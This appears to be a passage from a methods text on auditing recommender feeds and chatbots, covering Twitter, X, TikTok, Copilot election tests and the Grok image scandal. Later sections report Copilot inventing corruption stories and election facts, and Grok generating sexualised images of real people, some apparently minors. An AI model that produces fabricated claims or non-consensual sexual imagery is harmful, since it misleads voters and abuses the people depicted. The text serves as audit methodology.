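Toxic posts, meaning those with insults, threats or obscenities, would have an amplification of 50% if 15% of them appeared in the feed but only 10% of all posts did. In early 2023 their amplification was 49% (95% confidence interval 38% to 61%). They made up only about 2.2% of what the followed accounts published, so amplification of this size would raise their share of the feed to a little over 3%.

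Left-leaning volunteers saw proportionally more posts from accounts that shared their politics, but the 33 centre-right volunteers saw fewer. The sample had too few far-right volunteers to analyse.

The Facebook experiment had also compared a feed with the published posts, but it used six puppets instead of hundreds of real people. The real people, unlike the Pornhub volunteers, were reading posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. The method used each person's own subscriptions as the baseline, so it accounted for differences in whom people follow.

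The audit could not show why Twitter favoured toxic posts. Such posts attract more replies and likes, so a program that ranks posts by engagement could promote them without measuring toxicity. The baseline also covered two weeks of posts, so the measure cannot fully separate Twitter's choices from users' habits. Someone who logs in only in the morning will miss many evening posts even in an unranked feed. The end of free API access makes the audit difficult to repeat.

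### Testing audit methods on a simulated platform

Auditors of a real platform can't easily tell how much their choices affect the result, because nobody outside the company knows the right answer. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) built a platform where they knew the right answer.

They trained a model on 16.7 million posts that Horus had recorded in volunteers' feeds to predict whether a given user would like or retweet a given post. They then simulated 15 days of feeds for 6,363 real French Twitter accounts. In each session, the program collected recent posts from the accounts the user followed and ordered them twice, once by predicted engagement and once from newest to oldest. Any difference between the two feeds therefore came from the ranking.

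An audit with unrealistic accounts underestimated that difference. When the simulated users followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the typical post was about two hours older in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3.7 hours for realistic numbers of followed accounts. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, so a sock puppet that follows 50 would understate how far ranking favours older posts.

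By contrast, short sessions exaggerated how much ranking reduced the diversity of accounts in the feed. The reduction appeared to be 40% in the first ten posts, but it was 30% with realistic session lengths.

The ranking's apparent political bias depended on which users were examined. Across all users, ranking increased the visibility of far-right members of parliament by about 70%, which looks like a bias towards the right. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided the users by their politics, they found that most groups saw more of their own side. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more posts from Communist members and 31% fewer from President Macron's centrist party. They also saw more from some far-right members, apparently because those members shared their hostility to elites.

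An average across volunteers can therefore change with the mix of volunteers even if the algorithm stays the same. This is a problem for any audit that attracts mostly left-leaning people, as the Twitter one did. The simulation did not vary the number of volunteers, so it does not show how many an audit needs. Its ranking was also much simpler than Twitter's. The model of what people like was trained on data from the Horus volunteers, so their peculiarities may have carried over to the simulated users.

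### Who donates, and how to correct for it

*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) points out that people who agree to donate do not always go through with it, and that those who do may differ from those who drop out. In a study of four platforms, TikTok users were less likely to finish than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. The procedure probably puts some people off. In the TikTok study by Ur and colleagues, for example, participants have to save a link and come back once their file is ready.

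Small samples are common too. The catalogue of the free-software project GNUzilla listed an average of 31 daily users for the Pornhub extension. A larger sample reduces random error but does not make the volunteers typical. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, an extension for donating data about unwanted YouTube recommendations. More than 60,000 people in 191 countries installed it, but people who install a tool with that name may well be unhappier with YouTube than most users.

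Auditors can recruit from a survey panel whose members have already given their age, sex and politics, and give more weight to under-represented groups. Weighting helps only with traits the panel has recorded, and privacy-minded people may still refuse to take part. Files from the platform cover phone use, but they leave out suggestions the user ignored, which a browser extension would have saved.

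Random assignment deals with the remaining problem, uncertainty about what caused a difference. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,965 active US users of X from a panel run by the polling company YouGov. In 2023 they randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. A Chrome extension saved the first 100 posts each user would see in each feed, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person.

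Nature Asia, the journal's regional website, reports that the algorithmic feed contained more conservative and activist posts and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets. People who switched to it moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect.

One likely reason is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, so those accounts' posts also appeared in the chronological feed. If so, the baseline in Bouchaud's Twitter audit may understate the algorithm's influence, because earlier recommendations had helped determine whom the volunteers followed. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's help because X lets users choose between two feeds. They could measure the effect of the whole ranking system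 but could not tell which part of it favoured conservative posts.

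## Scrapers, open code and audits of generative AI

When content is public, auditors can collect it with a scraper and need neither volunteers nor lifelike accounts. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Choose the search terms, accounts, places and dates to cover.
2. Capture each page, or the data the server sends to fill it. Server data is tidier and often includes fields that never appear on the screen.
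3. Extract the fields the study needs, such as the author, date and number of views.
4. Remove duplicates, or decide to keep them. A video that turns up in three searches is one video but three appearances.
5. Label the content, for example by topic.
6. Check a sample of the labels by hand.
7. Publish the data, code and labelling rules, as far as privacy and the law allow.

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, used such a pipeline for AI Forensics to measure how often AI-generated images appear in TikTok and Instagram searches. In June 2025 they searched for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #trump, from accounts with Spanish, German and Polish internet addresses. They found no detection software that could cope with blurry or partly synthetic videos, so two people independently labelled the top 30 results of each search, without seeing hashtags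 or AI labels that might influence them. The two disagreed on about 10% of the first batch and 4% of later ones, and discussed each disagreement. About a quarter of TikTok's top results contained AI-generated images, and only around half of those carried an AI label. The share on Instagram was much lower, though the paper gives it as 4.9% in the text and between 2% and 3% in a table. The team chose the hashtags partly because AI images for them had already gone viral, so the TikTok figure may be too high for searches in general.

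Researchers can also use scraping to check official data. AI Forensics' *TikTok's Research API* started from a set of 260,000 videos, more than 70,000 of which researchers had been unable to retrieve through the API that TikTok offers them. The group scraped the missing videos one by one to look for an explanation. These included advertisements, videos from China and some of TikTok's own posts. In a later check, AI Forensics found that the API lacked data for one video in eight, and confirmed by scraping that those videos were public.

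### Why scrapers break

A scraper finds each field by its place in the page's code. If a platform renames the element that holds a video's title, the scraper may return an empty field or the wrong text. Researchers will soon notice a column of blanks, but plausible wrong text can end up in the results. Katya Viadziorchyk of AI Forensics says in *Digital detectives*, an interview for the EU funding programme NGI, that the group's pipelines can break each time YouTube, TikTok or Microsoft Copilot updates its interface.

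Platforms also show different interfaces to different visitors. *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (Romano, Angius and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same web address sometimes opened the chatbot and sometimes only the ordinary search page, presumably because Microsoft was testing several versions. Copilot also interrupted the collection with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. If researchers save the raw page, as Tracking Exposed's YouTube extension did, they can repair the extraction program and rerun it on old pages, but they can't recover data from days when the scraper captured nothing.

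### Open code, open data and repeatable results

Open code lets other people run and inspect the program, and open data lets them check the analysis. Repeating a result is harder, because a new team has to collect new data and reach the same finding.

Tracking Exposed's public code repository contains the browser extensions for YouTube and TikTok, which share much of their code, as well as Guardoni and a set of automated tests. The code is free software under version 3 of the Affero General Public License (AGPL), so anyone may run, study, change and share it. Anyone who offers a modified version as an online service must give its users the modified code. The collective never moved its Facebook, Amazon and Pornhub tools into this repository.

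Tracking Exposed (2023) discontinued its TikTok tool, the last it supported, in summer 2023. According to a notice from that August, parts of the code dated from 2016 and had become hard to maintain, even though the team had spent two years rewriting it. The licence still allows anyone to revive the code, but a new team would probably have to rewrite the parts that read each site's pages.

Readers can use the data and code from the collective's April 2022 report on Russia to check the calculation. But if they collected the data again, they would miss videos that TikTok or the people who posted them have since deleted, and the view counts would include later views.

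AI Forensics also says that it releases its auditing tools as free software. Its TikTok Global Observatory, launched in 2023, let anyone compare the videos that TikTok recommended to logged-out visitors in almost 200 countries and territories. The group told NGI that it aimed to share "some" of the code for its newer pipelines. Its data is easier to find. The Copilot answers are on Zenodo, a public research archive, and the 2025 study of AI images came with its datasets and analysis code. Analysis code only works on data already collected, but releasing a working scraper is riskier because a platform could study it and learn to block it.

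### When the system generates its output

A recommender selects from existing videos, so an auditor can record which ones it selected. A chatbot generates a new answer each time, picking words by probability. It can answer the same question correctly one day and falsely the next, so a single false answer proves only that the system can produce one.

Auditors have to repeat the question to estimate how often that happens. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten independent tests will all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Someone must then grade the answers, because the server's response doesn't mark statements as true or false.

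AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) applied this approach to Bing Chat, which Microsoft soon renamed Copilot. The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Bing search results. The study covered the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election two weeks later.

Academics and journalists helped write questions that a voter might ask, such as how to vote, who was standing and what the latest polls showed. The team turned these into templates, inserted the names of parties, candidates and topics, and had native speakers translate them, which produced 3,515 prompts in English, German, French and Italian. From 21 August to 2 October, automated browsers with no history submitted prompts from Swiss and German addresses. The team asked general questions daily and others less often. The December 2023 report gives a total of 5,759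 answers, but the dataset that Romano and colleagues later published has 5,561.

Thirteen coders graded 1,374 of the answers. They put any answer with a factual error in the error category. They counted an answer with no error as evasive if it was a refusal, changed the subject or included a warning that the information might be incomplete. They found that 420 answers (31%) contained an error, 538 (39%) were evasive and 416 (30%) were accurate. Some of the evasive answers may have been correct but included a disclaimer, so the share of correct answers may be higher than 30%.

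Voters would have found many of the errors hard to spot. AlgorithmWatch reported that on 12 September the chatbot put the Bavarian party Freie Wähler at 4% in the polls, when forecasts that day gave it between 12% and 17%. In Hesse it often named a former state premier as a lead candidate, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier.

The answers often changed when the team repeated a question. The team asked 13 times, in German, who was standing in Hesse. The answer included outdated candidates on 21 August, was correct three days later and was wrong again the following week. Only about a fifth of the answers were correct. Of 27 answers to a question in German about the next member of the Swiss government, 11 were accurate, 3 were evasive and 13 contained errors. Answers to the daily questions improved little as the elections approached, so it is unlikely that the errors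 arose simply because the information was not online yet.

The 31% error rate applies only to these questions, some of which were about scandals, where the chatbot tended to invent stories. The 1,374 graded answers came from only 597 different prompts, which the team did not choose at random. One coder usually graded each answer and consulted a second only when in doubt, so the study does not show how often two coders would have disagreed.

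The comparison between languages is less reliable. The coders rated 52% of the English answers accurate, compared with 28% of the German and 19% of the French. But for the most frequently repeated questions, the team prioritized grading German and French answers, so the English results came from a different mix of questions. This could explain part of the gap.

#### Microsoft's response and later tests

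Before publishing its first results in October, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the prompts. The company replied that it had made the chatbot more accurate and corrected some of the examples. It also recommended the stricter "Precise" setting for sensitive subjects, although the chatbot still opened in the "Balanced" setting that the researchers had used.

The researchers then retested the six prompts by hand, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. The new prompts were a sensible precaution, since a company can fix the examples it receives without fixing the underlying problem. The poll figures had improved, and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist channels on the messaging app Telegram. It still named the wrong Swiss candidates, and in two of three attempts it invented a story about a politician accused of corruption. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that Microsoft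 was "unable or unwilling to fix the problem", which is a strong conclusion for such a small test.

AlgorithmWatch continued the election tests with other partners. In August 2024, before further German state elections, it examined Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot with the research company CASM Technology. Marsh reports that the chatbots had improved in some respects but were still unsuitable as a source on politics. Companies said they now blocked many election questions. Blocking could lower the error rate without improving the remaining answers, so there is good reason to report refusals separately. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits its research with substantially improving Copilot's safeguards in German. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* found similar faults in chatbots' answers about the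 2025 German federal election. Companies have since replaced all the tested models, so the error rates are weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are in late 2026.

### Grok's images

AI Forensics' best-known later investigation of a chatbot examined images people made with Grok. In late December 2025, users of X flooded Grok with requests to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so AI Forensics could collect them without submitting any prompts. The study therefore measured what real users requested and received, unlike the Copilot study, which measured answers to the researchers' own questions.

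In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images it generated between 25 December and 1 January. AI models labelled both sets, a method called model annotation. Mistral 14B classified at least a quarter of the posts as requests for an image. A Gemini model checked each image for people, their apparent age and gender, recognisable public figures and "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), mistakenly describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images.

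Bouchaud reports that 94% of the images showed a person and that 55% of the images with people showed minimal attire. Multiplying the two gives 52% of all images, but the figure in the report's summary is 53%. Rounding does not explain the difference, since even 94.5% of 55.5% is only 52.4%. The gap of one percentage point matters little because the labels are uncertain by much more than that.

Bouchaud examined 100 images by hand and found that they confirmed the proportions. Even if those 100 were a random selection, the 95% margin of error for the 55% figure would be

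1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.098,

or about ten percentage points either way. The check makes a true share of 30% very unlikely, but it can't distinguish 50% from 60%. Errors can also cancel out. If the model missed ten bikinis and wrongly counted ten summer dresses, the total would still look right. Comparing the model's label with a human's for each image would reveal such mistakes, but the report gives no error rates of that kind.

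Rare categories are even harder to check this way. The model labeled 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, so a hand check of 100 images would include only about two of these. If the model had mistaken 1% of the adults for minors, nearly 200 of the 400 labels would be wrong. Bouchaud also reviewed the flagged images and identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. This corrected false alarms but could not find minors the model had labeled as adults. AI Forensics withheld the abusive images of young people to limit further harm, so outsiders cannot recheck those labels.

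#### A large sample and a random one

If Bouchaud had drawn the 20,000 images at random, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point. The report describes the collection only as unfiltered and "not exhaustive". Even a large unfiltered collection can be biased, for example if X's search favours popular posts or users have already deleted some images.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published two other estimates in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, their own for *The New York Times* and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that did use a random sample.

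| Estimate | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, unfiltered | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the dates and definitions differ. All three estimates relied on AI labelling, so they could share some errors.

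The dates also limit how far Bouchaud's figure can be generalized, because the sample comes mostly from before a surge in Grok's image generation. On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns X, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok generated 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

#### Minimal attire and consent

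None of these percentages measures how many images were non-consensual. A woman may ask for a picture of herself in a bikini, and the person in an image may not exist. An image can also violate someone's consent without showing minimal attire. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. This suggests that many users were altering other people's pictures. But the figures include people who only asked Grok a question, and the author of a post is not always the person in the photograph. To measure consent, researchers would need to link each generated image to the request and the original photograph, and ideally ask the person shown whether they consented.

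Some accounts soon dropped the distinction between sexualised and non-consensual images. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident database, describes the CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images as three million non-consensual ones.

#### What X changed

The first apparent response was a post from Grok's own account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what xAI, the company that makes Grok and owns X, knew or was doing. Musk wrote on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

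French authorities had opened an investigation the day before, and AI Forensics published its report on 5 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation the same day. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January.

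On 8 or 9 January, X restricted image generation to paying users. In mid-January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok would also stop generating such images of real people where they were illegal.

By 13–14 January the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards, which is plausible given the size of the fall. But the users had also changed, with verified accounts generating 22% of the images before the paid restriction and almost all of them afterwards. Comparing the same verified users before and after would help separate the effect of new filters from that of the change in users.

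The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported the images of suspected minors to the French authorities.
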